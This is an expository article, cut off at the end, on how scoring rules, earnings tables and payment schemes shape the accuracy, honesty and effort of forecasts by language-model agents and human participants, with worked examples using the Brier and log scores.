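# Paying AI Agents for Accurate Forecasts: How Scoring Rules and Earnings Tables Affect Effort and Accuracy

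## Forecasts, scores and payoffs: the basic terms

A payoff for forecasting is the points, money or other reward given for a forecast, based on the forecast and the outcome. Economists use such payoffs to pay people in experiments, and researchers now apply the same idea to AI agents. These agents are programs built around a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that read a question, sometimes look things up, and answer with a prediction. Some researchers describe the payoff in the model's instructions, while others use it to train the model.

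del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, gave a task of this kind to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two language models from OpenAI. According to the instructions, the model is adviser to an importer who needs to know next period's price of a product. In each of 50 periods six agents name a price, a formula turns the average of their answers into the actual price (with a little random noise), and each agent earns points according to its own error: 1,300 for a perfect forecast, fewer as the miss grows, none once it reaches 7. "The smaller your prediction errors, the greater your earnings," the instructions read. From the second period on, the model also sees past prices, its own past forecasts and its total earnings so far.

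del Rio-Chanona and colleagues gave their models instructions taken almost word for word from a laboratory experiment with human participants, which Heemeijer, Hommes, Sonnemans and Tuinstra published in 2009. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) explains that experimental economists often pay for performance because they want to observe effort that participants find burdensome. The 2009 participants received an earnings table with their instructions that listed the points for each size of error, presumably so that they would not have to work through a quadratic formula fifty times. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues left out both the table and the sentence that pointed to it, so they told their models that smaller errors earn more, but not how much more.

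### Forecasts and how to score them

The price adviser makes a point forecast, a single number such as 62. A probability forecast states how likely an event is on a scale from 0 to 1, such as a 0.7 chance that the price will rise above 60. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as outputs of the same problem. Both are based on a probability distribution over possible outcomes, and a point forecast is a summary of that distribution.

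A request to "predict the price" doesn't specify which summary of the possible prices to report. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance to a price of 50 and a 40% chance to a price of 100, the mean is 70 and the median is 50, and either is a defensible answer. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) argues that such a request has no clear meaning until the person asking either names the summary they want or discloses in advance how they will measure the error. The best answer is the mean under squared error and the median under absolute error. In the paper's simulation of a volatile asset price, a "pessimist" who forecast 0.05 every day had a slightly lower average absolute error (0.96) than a statistician who forecast the true mean (0.97). A forecaster with the statistician's knowledge who reported the median instead had an error of 0.86. Showing forecasters how they will be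 paid therefore helps specify what they are being asked to predict.

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. Squared error, for example, gives a score of 4 to a forecast of 62 when the price turns out to be 60. The payoff is what the agent receives as a result. In the price experiment, an error of 2 earns about 1,194 points.

The two common scoring rules for probability forecasts are the Brier score and the log score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives as a reference point for an unskilled predictor. The log score is the natural logarithm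 of the probability given to what actually happened, so higher is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it does not. The two scores differ sharply when a forecast near 0 or 1 turns out wrong. A forecast of 0.001 for an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.998, close to the worst possible score of 1. Its log score is −6.9, and log scores fall without limit as the probability approaches zero.

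Both rules are strictly proper. *Provably Efficient Algorithm for Best Scoring Rule Identification* (2025) takes the definition from Savage's work of 1971: a scoring rule is proper if, by the forecaster's own belief, no other report has a better expected score than the belief itself, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. For the Brier score the proof takes a line. A forecaster who believes $p$ and reports $q$ has an expected score of

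$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The term $p(1-p)$ is the uncertainty of the event, which no report can change. The term $(q-p)^2$ penalizes the gap between belief and report, and is zero only when the two are equal. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who forecast an event with a true probability of 0.6. Alice reports 0.6 and has an expected Brier score of 0.24, while Bob reports 1 and has an expected score of 0.40. Counting correct calls would rate them equal, since both would bet on yes. Absolute error is worse because it favors Bob, whose expected error is 0.40 compared with Alice's 0.48. Anyone paid by absolute error therefore does best to exaggerate.

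Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 events given a forecast of 0.7 will happen. A forecaster can be well calibrated and still know very little. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested models on 965 questions about news events, 28.5% of which resolved to yes. A forecaster who answered 0.285 to every question would have had perfect calibration on that set and a Brier score of 0.204, without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

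### How a payoff can reach an agent

We can't safely assume that a language model will read the terms, want the money or work accordingly, as a person hired to forecast would. A payoff might still affect the model's forecasts in four ways.

A stated payoff is one described in the prompt, the text the model receives. It changes only what the model reads. Belotti and colleagues used a simple version on puzzles and arithmetic. In one prompt they promised the model a bonus of 50 cents for each correct answer, and in another they told it there would be no compensation. No money changed hands, and the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how it responds to a text, did not change. If such a promise affects the model's answers, it does so in the same way as any other sentence in a prompt.

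Earnings feedback adds past earnings to the text of later rounds. The weights stay fixed here too, but the model's context (all the text it has available when it answers) grows, and anything it learns from that context is lost when the run ends. The price agents saw a running total of their earnings. Most of the information in that total was already available to them, since they also saw every past price and forecast and could calculate their errors by subtraction. The total also gave them a clue to how errors converted into points, which the prompt had left out.

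A training reward changes the model's weights. In reinforcement learning, the usual method, the model produces several answers, a program scores them, and an update makes the better ones more likely. Turtel and colleagues drew eight forecasts per question and compared each with the average of its group. If there were only two forecasts, 0.8 and 0.6, and the event happened, their Brier scores would be 0.04 and 0.16, which average 0.10, and the update would favour the reasoning that led to 0.8. The payoff doesn't have to be described to the model, and the effect lasts after the conversation ends.

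A payoff can also improve forecasts through selection, by influencing the people who choose between models. Someone scores several models and keeps or deploys the highest scorer, so the forecasts improve although no model has changed. The best single models in the study by Belotti and colleagues solved 82.5% of the tasks, while a participant who picked the best model for each task would have reached 93.1%. That figure somewhat overstates the benefit of selection, because the picks are based on the same runs used to calculate it. People who use different scores may also select different models. Among five models that Yang and colleagues singled out in their 2025 comparison, GPT-5 had the best Brier score, while Claude Sonnet 4 narrowly had the lowest calibration error.

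In practice, developers combine these routes. A company might train a model on the log score, mention the score in the prompt and keep the best of five versions. Nobody could then tell from the final accuracy figure which of the three routes was responsible for it.

### Effort, ability and honest reporting

Effort tires people, or at least takes time that has other uses. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives the resulting rule: an agent acquires information only when it costs less than the payment the agent can expect to gain from it. A language model feels no fatigue, and providers charge the user for its reasoning tokens, the pieces of text it generates while working towards an answer. Unless the designer subtracts that charge from the payoff, the model has no cost to weigh against a better score.

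Belotti and colleagues conclude that language models have "no effort margin to adjust", because each query sets off a fixed computation. This seems right for a single token but not for a whole response, since a model can write two lines of reasoning or forty before it answers. An agent with tools can vary its effort even more. Xu and colleagues describe such an agent as a loop in which the model repeatedly picks an action, such as searching, calling a tool or stopping, and takes in the result, until it issues a forecast. Belotti and colleagues' experiment also left models less room than usual to vary their effort, because it capped output at 2,048 tokens and set reasoning to "high" wherever a model had an adjustable setting.

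In other studies, the amount of work does vary. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, put short prefixes before tasks for five models, all now old. A prefix that called the task meaningless shortened the answers and lowered their effort as rated by a judging model. Encouraging prefixes, including promises of money, had mixed effects. In the training study by Turtel and colleagues, the same starting model produced an average of 363 tokens when trained with one reward and 2,692 with another.

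Effort in a language model, then, means the number of reasoning tokens, searches or tool calls it uses. The word does not imply feeling. More effort does not guarantee a better forecast. Of the five models that Turtel and colleagues trained, the one with the 2,692 tokens had the worst Brier score, although the ranking is not firm because the main comparison used one training run for each reward.

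Ability is what a forecaster can achieve when it does all the work it is able to do. The distinction between ability and effort matters only if models sometimes fall short of their best, and apparently they do. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. In 25 of 28 combinations of model and task, blind judging models found the work better when the model writing it had been urged to perform well. Each model's weights were the same with and without this urging. However, these were writing tasks, and the judges may have rewarded length and polish that would not make a forecast more accurate.

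Honest reporting means stating the probability one has arrived at, however much or little work went into it. Chen and Yu (2021) explain in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design* that any proper scoring rule elicits a truthful report of a prediction the forecaster has already formed. However, the rule may pay too little for better information to make searching for it worthwhile.

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.8, and a careful reader of the news would arrive at that figure. One forecaster reads nothing and honestly reports 0.5. A second reads everything, cannot make sense of it, and also reports 0.5. A third reads the news, arrives at 0.8, and reports 1 in the hope of a perfect score. A fourth does the same reading and reports 0.8. Their expected Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.25, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.16. The third forecaster exaggerates but still scores better than the first, who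 is honest. The first two get the same score, so nobody can tell from the scores alone whether a forecaster lacked effort or ability. Honesty is even harder to check with a language model, because the usual way to learn what probability it has arrived at is to ask it.

### What an experiment has to vary

The price experiment cannot show whether changing the payoff, with all else fixed, changes the forecasts, because del Rio-Chanona and colleagues gave every agent the same sentences about earnings. They varied the model, the number of earlier messages available to it and the randomness of its output. They were testing whether language models behave like human participants, and a constant payoff was the right choice for that.

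Testing the effect of a payoff requires two conditions that differ only in the payoff. For stated payoffs, Belotti and colleagues changed only the sentence about payment. Zhou and Ackerman kept the task and the competition the same and changed only whether winning would lead to an outcome the model had ranked high or low in earlier choices. The judges preferred the side with the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. For training rewards, Turtel and colleagues kept the starting model, the data and the number of training steps the same and changed only the scoring rule.

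Even a clear difference between two such conditions does not establish its cause. In the example with prices of 50 and 100, switching from squared to absolute error moves the best forecast from 70 to 50 with no extra work or new information. To show that a payoff increased effort, an experimenter must therefore also count tokens or searches.

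## What an earnings table for small errors rewards

The points in the price experiment come from a short formula. If $e$ is the distance between the forecast and the price, the forecaster earns

$$\text{points}(e)=\max\left(1300-\frac{1300}{49}\,e^2,\;0\right).$$

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues calculated their models' earnings this way without showing them the formula. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, used the same formula in a simulated stock market with 15 language models. Their prompt includes the full earnings table that human participants received in a similar experiment, published in 2008. That table has more than 130 rows, mostly in steps of 0.05, and the participants got one Dutch guilder for every 1,300 points. A few of its rows are enough to show the pattern. The last column and the row for an error of 20 follow from the formula.

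| Error | Points | Extra points for cutting the error by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,293 | 7 |
| 3 | 1,061 | 73 |
| 5 | 637 | 126 |
| 6 | 345 | 153 |
| 6.5 | 179 | 166 |
| 7 | 0 | 179 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

Because the formula squares the error, the same improvement earns more points when the error is larger, up to an error of 7. A forecaster who cuts an error from 6.5 to 6 gains 166 points. One who is 0.5 off can gain at most 7 more points, or about half a guilder cent. A forecaster who cuts an error from 20 to 10 gains nothing, because both errors are above 7.

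Seven points are also hard to notice because the price in the markets of del Rio-Chanona and colleagues includes random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Even a forecaster who knew everything except the noise would lose about 7 points per period on average, and the loss would vary by about 9 points from one period to the next. The table therefore gives an accurate forecaster little reason to improve, especially if more accuracy takes work. Very large errors cause a different problem. Saxena and colleagues accept forecasts of up to 1,000, so an agent can miss by hundreds and earn zero for many periods in a row. Its earnings then don't show whether its forecasts are getting closer.

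### Mean, median and mode

A forecaster who is unsure of the price also has to decide which number to report. Suppose she gives a 40% chance to a price of 50, 25% to 60 and 35% to 80. The mean of her belief is 63, the median is 60, and the mode (the most likely value) is 50. Each is the best report under some payoff rule.

Take first a squared penalty with no floor, so that large misses lead to negative points. If the price $Y$ has mean $\mu$, the expected squared error of a report $x$ is

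$$E\left[(Y-x)^2\right]=\operatorname{Var}(Y)+(x-\mu)^2.$$

The variance does not depend on the report, and the other term is zero only at $x=\mu$. She should report 63.

Under an absolute penalty, the best report depends on how much probability lies on each side of it. If she is considering 55, raising the report by 1 brings it closer to the price with probability 0.6 and takes it further away with probability 0.4, so her expected error falls by 0.2. Above 60, only 35% of the probability lies higher, so each further step adds 0.3 to the expected error, and she should stop at 60, the median.

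If she gets a prize only for landing within 1 of the price, she should report 50, which wins 40% of the time. A narrow band therefore roughly rewards reporting the mode. The exact rule, which Gneiting gives, is to report the midpoint of whichever interval of the band's width contains the most probability. If the prize goes to anyone within 5 of the price, her best report becomes 55, which wins at both 50 and 60, even though she considers a price of 55 impossible.

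Gneiting did not know in 2009 whether some other payoff would make the exact mode the best report. *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018) cites a proof by Heinrich from 2014 that the mode is not "elicitable", meaning that no scoring function singles it out for every belief. Counts, such as the number of sales in a day, are easier. For these, a penalty for anything but an exact hit works, and it is essentially the only one that does, according to Heinrich-Mertsching (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*

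Gneiting cites Savage's 1971 result that, under mild conditions, squared error is the only penalty depending solely on the size of the error that makes the mean the best report for every belief, apart from changes of scale. Any earnings table based on the size of the error that departs from a parabola will therefore reward a report other than the mean for at least some beliefs.

Dividing the error by the actual price, as many businesses do, can make the less likely price the better report, because the same miss counts for more when the actual price is low. If the price will be 50 with probability 0.4 or 100 with probability 0.6, a report of 100 has an expected percentage error of 40%, while a report of 50 has an expected percentage error of 30%.

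### What the zero floor changes

The 1,300-point formula applies a squared penalty to errors up to 7, but larger errors earn nothing, so the mean can be a very poor report. Suppose the price will be 50 with probability 0.6 or 70 with probability 0.4. The mean is 58, which misses by 8 or 12 and earns nothing either way. A report of 50 earns 1,300 points with probability 0.6, or 780 on average.

How far apart do the prices have to be for this to happen? Let the gap between them be $g$ and the probability of the likelier one $p$. While both prices lie within 7 of the mean, reporting the mean earns $1300\,[1-p(1-p)g^2/49]$ on average. Once the gap is at least 7, reporting the likelier price earns $1300p$. The mean is the better report only as long as

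$$g<\frac{7}{\sqrt{p}}.$$

When two prices are possible, with odds of 60 to 40, the best report switches from the mean to the more likely price once the gap between them reaches about 9. If the prices are 50 and 58, reporting the mean of 53.2 earns 892 points on average, compared with 780 for reporting 50. If they are 50 and 60, reporting the mean earns only 663 on average, and the best report is 50.

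This jump has a general explanation. The payoff divided by 1,300 is $1-(e/7)^2$, cut off at zero. Statisticians call this shape the Epanechnikov kernel and use it to smooth data. *A Statistical Learning Approach to Modal Regression* (Feng, Fan and Suykens, 2017) lists it among the functions that can be used to fit a curve to the mode of the data rather than its mean. The method picks the curve with the most data close to it and gives no weight to points outside a chosen width. As the width shrinks, the target approaches the mode.

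The earnings table has a fixed width of 7, so what it rewards depends on how uncertain the forecaster is. If all the prices she thinks possible fit into a range of 7, the floor never matters and her best report is exactly the mean. If they are spread over hundreds, the table works much like a prize for landing in a narrow band.

In a calm market this may make no difference. Gneiting cites a 1969 result of Granger's that covers any belief symmetric around a single peak. The mean, median and mode of such a belief are the same number, which is the best report with or without the floor.

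The table causes problems when the forecaster's belief is lopsided or has two peaks, as it might during a price bubble. A forecaster who sees a 70% chance that the price will be 300 and a 30% chance that it will crash to 100 earns 910 points on average by reporting 300 and nothing by reporting the mean of 240, so she does best to leave the crash out of her forecast. Anyone who reads 300 as her expected price will overestimate it by 60.

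The floor does keep participants from owing money. Without it, a single miss of 20 would deduct 9,312 points, more than a participant could earn in seven perfect periods, and few people would join an experiment on those terms. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* imposes a similar "limited-liability" constraint, under which the agent never has to pay. A designer could keep payments positive and still reward forecasting the mean by widening the parabola until no plausible miss reaches the floor. But a parabola that reaches zero at an error of 100 pays 1,294 points for an error of 7, so a good forecast would earn almost the same as a mediocre one.

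### From prices to probabilities

Forecasting the probability that the price will rise above 60 is a special case of the same problem. If the outcome is 1 when the price rises above 60 and 0 when it does not, its mean is the probability of a 1, as Gneiting points out. The strict properness of the Brier score therefore follows from applying the result about squared error and the mean to this outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier as the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", in 1950.

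The Brier score stays proper only if the squared error is not capped. Suppose a designer copies the shape of the price table and pays 1,300 points for a perfect probability forecast, falling with the squared error to zero at an error of 0.5 or more. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 and reports it earns 832 points if the event happens and none otherwise, or 582 on average. If she reported 1, she would earn 910 on average. Under this payoff, anyone who thinks an event is more likely than not earns the most on average by reporting 1.

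For the log score, the expected score of a forecaster who believes $p$ and reports $q$ is

$$p\ln q+(1-p)\ln(1-q).$$

Its slope with respect to $q$ is

$$\frac{p}{q}-\frac{1-p}{1-q}=\frac{p-q}{q(1-q)}.$$

The slope is positive when the report is below the belief and negative when it is above, so the expected score has a single peak at $q=p$. The log score is therefore strictly proper too. The expected loss from reporting $q$ instead of $p$ is

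$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

a quantity known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The corresponding loss under the Brier score is $(q-p)^2$.

These two expressions explain why only the log score punishes a confident mistake without limit: $q$ and $1-q$ appear in its denominators and may be close to zero. The scores for an event that does happen show the contrast:

| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
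|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | −2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | −4.61 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9998 | −9.21 |
| 0 | 1 | −∞ |

If an event happens, having forecast it at 0.0001 instead of 0.01 barely changes the Brier score but doubles the log penalty. A forecaster therefore has less reason to avoid exaggerating under the Brier score. If she believes 0.9 and reports 0.99, her expected Brier score worsens from 0.090 to 0.098, and her expected log score from −0.33 to −0.47. If she reports 1, her expected Brier score is only 0.10, but her expected log score is minus infinity.

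A strictly proper scoring rule guarantees that an honest forecast earns the most on average, but the margin may be tiny. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes 0.70 but reports 0.75 loses an average of 0.0025. At 1,300 points per unit of score, that is about 3 points, so earnings barely change near the best answer, as in the price table.

The choice of score can also change which forecaster ranks higher. Suppose 97 of 100 events happen, and one forecaster gives every event a probability of 0.999 while another gives every event 0.9. The first has the better Brier score, 0.030 against 0.034, but the worse log score, −0.21 against −0.17. Neither reported the right probability, 0.97, and Waghmare and Ziegel explain that proper scores can rank such imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. A developer who chooses a score for selecting or training models is therefore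 also choosing which errors to tolerate.

A price forecaster could also report her whole distribution instead of a single number. The continuous ranked probability score, which Waghmare and Ziegel describe as the most popular score for real-valued quantities in meteorology, can grade such a report. It adds up the Brier scores of the forecast probabilities that the price will fall below each threshold. It is strictly proper, and it equals the absolute error when the forecast puts all its weight on one number. Suppose she thinks the price will be 50 with 60% probability and 70 with 40%. The best single number, 50, has an expected score of 8 (lower is better), while reporting both prices with those probabilities has an expected score of 4.8, so a forecaster paid by this score has no reason to hide the less likely price.

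### Risk aversion

All of these derivations compare average payoffs. But people often accept a lower average for more certainty, so a payoff that rewards honesty on average can still lead them to report dishonestly. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* gives an example with an analyst who forecasts whether a project will succeed and receives 100 times one minus the Brier score. The analyst believes the probability of success is 0.75. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25. A report of 0.5 pays 75 either way, so an analyst who dislikes risk enough will choose it over the honest report.

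Milder risk aversion distorts the report less. The paper assumes exponential utility, a standard model in which an agent's attitude to a gamble does not change with its wealth. An analyst indifferent to risk would want 50 in place of a coin flip for 100 or nothing. Under this model, an analyst who would accept 38 does best to report about 0.68 instead of 0.75. The paper cites earlier work by Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, which also found that risk-averse agents tend to shade their reports towards equal probabilities.

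Risk aversion affects reports under the price table in a similar way. If a forecaster believes the price has a 60% chance of being 50 and a 40% chance of being 60, a report of 50 earns either 1,300 points or nothing, and 780 on average. A report of 55 is 5 off in both cases and earns 637 points for certain. A cautious forecaster may well report 55, even though it is not the mean, median or mode of her beliefs.

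In the paper's remedy, a designer who knows how risk-averse the agent is sets the payments so that the agent's utility, rather than the money itself, follows a proper scoring rule. Honest reporting then gives the agent the highest expected utility, but the payments are right for only one degree of risk aversion.

The paper also shows that a designer can do very little without that knowledge. Apart from rules that ignore the report and some special payments for claims of certainty, only one kind of rule keeps honesty optimal for every degree of risk aversion. It pays a higher amount if the outcome the agent called more likely occurs, and a lower amount otherwise. Reports of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 all earn the same under such a rule, so the designer learns only whether the agent's belief is above or below one half.

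The designer can avoid this problem by paying in chances of winning a prize instead of in varying amounts. The paper cites work by Lambert showing that randomizing over fixed prizes can elicit exact probabilities. For example, the designer could turn the analyst's payment into a percentage chance of winning a single prize. The analyst would then have an overall 81.25% chance of winning after honestly reporting 0.75, compared with 75% after reporting 0.5. Since the analyst either gets the prize or does not, no report offers a safer amount, and anyone who wants the prize should prefer the higher chance.

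It is unclear what risk aversion would mean for a language model that receives no money. A model might still imitate the cautious human forecasters whose writing it learned from, and report probabilities closer to one half than the evidence warrants. Its forecasts would then look like a risk-averse agent's, but adjusting the payments might not correct them.

### What the theory assumes

Waghmare and Ziegel state the central assumption that a rational agent has a belief about the outcome and issues the forecast that minimizes its expected penalty. The mathematics shows which report such an agent should choose, but not that any particular person or language model is such an agent. To be one, a language model would have to hold something like a definite probability distribution, understand the payoff, work out the best report, and produce that report instead of the number that usually follows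 in similar texts.

The derivations also assume that an agent's forecast does not affect the outcome, but in the laboratory markets it does. With six forecasters, an agent that raises its forecast by 1 changes the price by about 0.16, and in the stock market of Saxena and colleagues the change is upwards. To earn the most points, an agent would have to account for this effect and for what it expected the other five to do.

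The market results so far do not show whether models maximize their points. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues told their models to maximize earnings, and Saxena and colleagues gave theirs the full earnings table. In both studies, the models' behaviour mostly did not fit rational expectations, the standard benchmark in economics. But that benchmark also requires agents to know how the market sets its price, so a model could fail to meet it even while trying to maximize its points.

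A simpler test would remove the market. An experimenter could tell a model that the price will be 50 with probability 0.6 or 70 with probability 0.4, and ask for a forecast once under the earnings table and once under the same parabola without the floor. A model that maximized its expected points would answer 50 under the table and 58 without the floor. If it gave the same number both times, changing the payoff would have had no effect on its forecast.

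## When a scoring rule pays for effort

The forecasters in the last section already had their beliefs and only had to decide what to report. But forming a good belief usually takes research, and even a proper scoring rule may pay too little for it. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) studied how to choose the proper scoring rule that gives a forecaster the most reason to work.

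Their model has a principal, who wants the forecast, and an agent, who makes it. The two interact in four steps:

1. The principal announces a scoring rule. Every payment must lie between 0 and 1.
2. The agent decides whether to pay a fixed cost for a signal, such as the results of a search. If it pays, it updates its belief. Otherwise it keeps its prior belief.
3. The agent reports a probability, which may or may not be the one it believes.
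4. The outcome becomes known, and the principal pays the agent according to the rule.

The agent buys the signal if the expected gain in payment exceeds the cost. In the version of the model in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, the agent knows the cost but the principal does not, so the principal looks for the rule that keeps the signal worth buying up to the highest possible cost. The limits on payments are essential, because without them the principal could get any amount of effort by multiplying every payment by a large enough number.

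### Two payments for the same research

Suppose an event has a prior probability of 0.5, and research will move the agent's belief to 0.8 or 0.2, with equal chances. A Brier payment gives the agent one minus the Brier score, or $1-(p-y)^2$ for a report $p$ and an outcome $y$. An agent that does no research reports 0.5 and gets 0.75 whatever happens. After research it gets 0.96 with probability 0.8 and 0.36 with probability 0.2, which averages 0.84.

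The principal could instead pay 1 if the report is on the same side of 0.5 as the outcome and nothing otherwise. Under this threshold payment, an agent that does no research can only guess.

| | Without research | With research | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier payment | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Threshold payment | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

If the research costs 0.2, an agent on the Brier payment would net 0.64 with the research and 0.75 without it, so it skips the research. On the threshold payment, it would net 0.60 with the research and 0.50 without it, so it does the research.

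The Brier payment gives an agent little reason to work because it pays an uninformed forecaster well. A report of 0.5 earns 0.75 whatever the outcome, and even perfect knowledge adds only 0.25. To make research worthwhile at a cost of 0.2, the principal would have to raise the highest Brier payment from 1 to about 2.2, and an agent that did no research and reported 0.5 would then collect 1.67.

The threshold payment has the same weakness as the rule that suits every degree of risk aversion: reports of 0.6 and 0.9 earn the same. Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a little of a strictly proper rule fixes this and barely weakens the incentive to do research. For example, if the payment is 90% threshold and 10% Brier, doing the research raises the agent's expected earnings by 0.279, still well above its cost of 0.2. Honest reporting is now strictly best, but only by a small margin. An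 agent that believes 0.8 and reports 0.9 loses 0.001 on average.

### Why the best rule has a kink at the prior

Every proper scoring rule has a curve that shows how much an honest agent expects to earn at each belief $q$. Call its height $u(q)$. For the Brier payment the curve is a shallow bowl, $1-q(1-q)$. For the threshold payment it is the larger of $q$ and $1-q$, which makes a V with its point at 0.5. If the prior is $q_0$, the reward for research is

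$$\text{gain}=E[u(q)]-u(q_0),$$

the average height of the curve at the beliefs research may lead to, minus its height at the prior. A principal who wants this gain to be large needs a curve that is low at the prior and rises steeply on both sides.

Li and colleagues prove that, among proper rules with payments between 0 and 1, a V with its point at the prior gives the largest gain, whatever the signal. That gain is

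$$\frac{E[\max(q-q_0,\,0)]}{\max(q_0,\,1-q_0)}.$$

In the example this comes to $0.15/0.5=0.30$, so no other rule within the same limits could beat the threshold payment. To use this result, the principal needs to know the prior but not how informative the research will be.

The position of the kink matters a great deal for rare events. Suppose the prior is 0.2, and research raises the probability to 0.5 a quarter of the time and lowers it to 0.1 otherwise. If the principal still pays the agent for reporting on the right side of 0.5, the agent can answer "no" without doing research and be right 80% of the time. Research never leads to a better answer, so the gain from doing it is zero. With the kink at 0.2, the rule pays 1 if the agent reports more than 0.2 and the event happens, and 0.25 if it reports less than 0.2 and the event doesn't happen. The gain is then about 0.094, compared with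 0.03 for the Brier payment. The principal needs only a roughly correct prior, since Li and colleagues show that misjudging it by 0.01 reduces the gain by at most 0.03.

Under the Brier payment, the gain equals the average squared change in belief, so weak signals earn very little. Research that moves a belief from 0.5 to 0.55 or 0.45 has a gain of 0.0025 under the Brier payment and 0.05 under the threshold payment, a factor of 20. Research that settles the question has gains of 0.25 and 0.50, a factor of only 2. Li and colleagues prove that when the best rule yields a gain of $c$, the Brier payment yields at least $c^2$. The gains of 0.30 and 0.09 in the first example are this worst case. But a principal who doesn't know the prior can improve on the Brier payment's guarantee by at most a factor of 32 with any single rule.

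Risk aversion can raise or lower the amount an agent would pay for research. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* considers an agent that faces the threshold payment and can do research that moves its belief from 0.5 to either 0.75 or 0.25. An agent indifferent to risk would pay up to 0.25 for this research. A mildly risk-averse agent would pay up to 0.263, because the research replaces an even gamble with a safer one. An extremely risk-averse agent would pay almost nothing, because it might do the work and still receive no payment.

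### Averaging over many questions

Forecasters usually answer many questions and receive the average of their scores. Li and colleagues show that averaging can be a poor incentive when a forecaster makes a single decision about whether to work on all the questions. Their motivating example is a course where students grade each other's homework against a list of criteria. Each student decides whether to read the submission, and reading it may reveal something about any of the criteria.

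Suppose there are ten yes-or-no questions, each with a prior of 0.5, and research has a one in ten chance of revealing the answer to each, independently of the others. On average the agent learns one answer, which raises its expected threshold payment on that question from 0.5 to 1. If the principal pays the average over all ten questions, the expected gain is 0.05. If the principal instead lets the agent do the research and then choose which question counts, the gain is about 0.33, because there is a 65% chance that the agent knows at least one answer. If the research costs 0.2, it is worthwhile for the agent only when it can choose the question. With 100 questions and a one in a hundred chance for each, the gain from averaging falls to 0.005, while the gain from choosing stays near 0.32. In the worst case, the shortfall from averaging grows in proportion to the number of questions.

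The comparison holds only if the agent must do all of the research or none of it. If it could stop partway, it would stop after finding one answer, and the principal would get little help with the other nine. Li and colleagues mention a later extension in which the agent chooses its effort separately for each task. In that extension, a good rule requires several correct predictions instead of one.

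### When the Brier and log scores are the right choice

Chen and Yu give a reason to use a smooth rule instead of a kinked one. They assume that the principal knows only a set of possible signals and wants the largest worst-case gain. They also limit only the average payment to an honest agent, not each payment. This allows the log score, which has no lower limit and so cannot satisfy a limit on every payment.

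For an agent that buys a single signal, Chen and Yu show that the quadratic rule, of which the Brier payment is the two-outcome case, is never the only best choice. The smooth rules come into their own when the agent can keep refining its forecast and each new piece of information moves its belief only slightly. For such small steps,

$$\text{gain}\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,u''(q)\,\operatorname{Var}(\text{change in belief}),$$

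where $u''(q)$ is the curvature of the earnings curve at the agent's current belief. A V has no curvature except at its point, so an agent whose belief has moved away from the prior gains nothing from further small steps.

If the principal doesn't know at which beliefs the agent will be able to learn more, she should spread the curvature evenly, because the worst case would be that those beliefs fall on a flatter stretch. Even curvature gives a parabola, which corresponds to the quadratic rule, and Chen and Yu prove that this rule is best among smooth rules in this setting.

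The log score is best if the agent learns as one does from repeated tosses of a biased coin, where beliefs near 0 or 1 move less with each toss. If the agent's belief $q$ has the weight of 99 tosses, the change in belief from the next toss has a variance of $q(1-q)/100^2$. Under the Brier payment, the gain from that toss is less than a fifth as large at a belief of 0.05 as at 0.5. The log score's curvature, $1/[q(1-q)]$, exactly cancels this difference, so the agent has the same incentive to continue at either belief.

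Research on price forecasts also earns about 26.5 points for each unit by which it reduces the variance of the forecaster's belief, as long as the floor of the 1,300-point table has no effect. Cutting the standard deviation from 2 to 1 gains 80 points on average, and cutting it from 1 to 0.5 gains another 20. If the second cut takes as much work as the first, many forecasters will stop after the first. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* cites a 2026 result by Wu that a principal who wants the most precise signal about a continuous quantity should pay the whole budget if the report is close enough to the truth and nothing otherwise. A narrow-band prize can therefore be the strongest incentive for precision, even though it distorts what a forecaster with a lopsided belief reports.

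### Research that takes time

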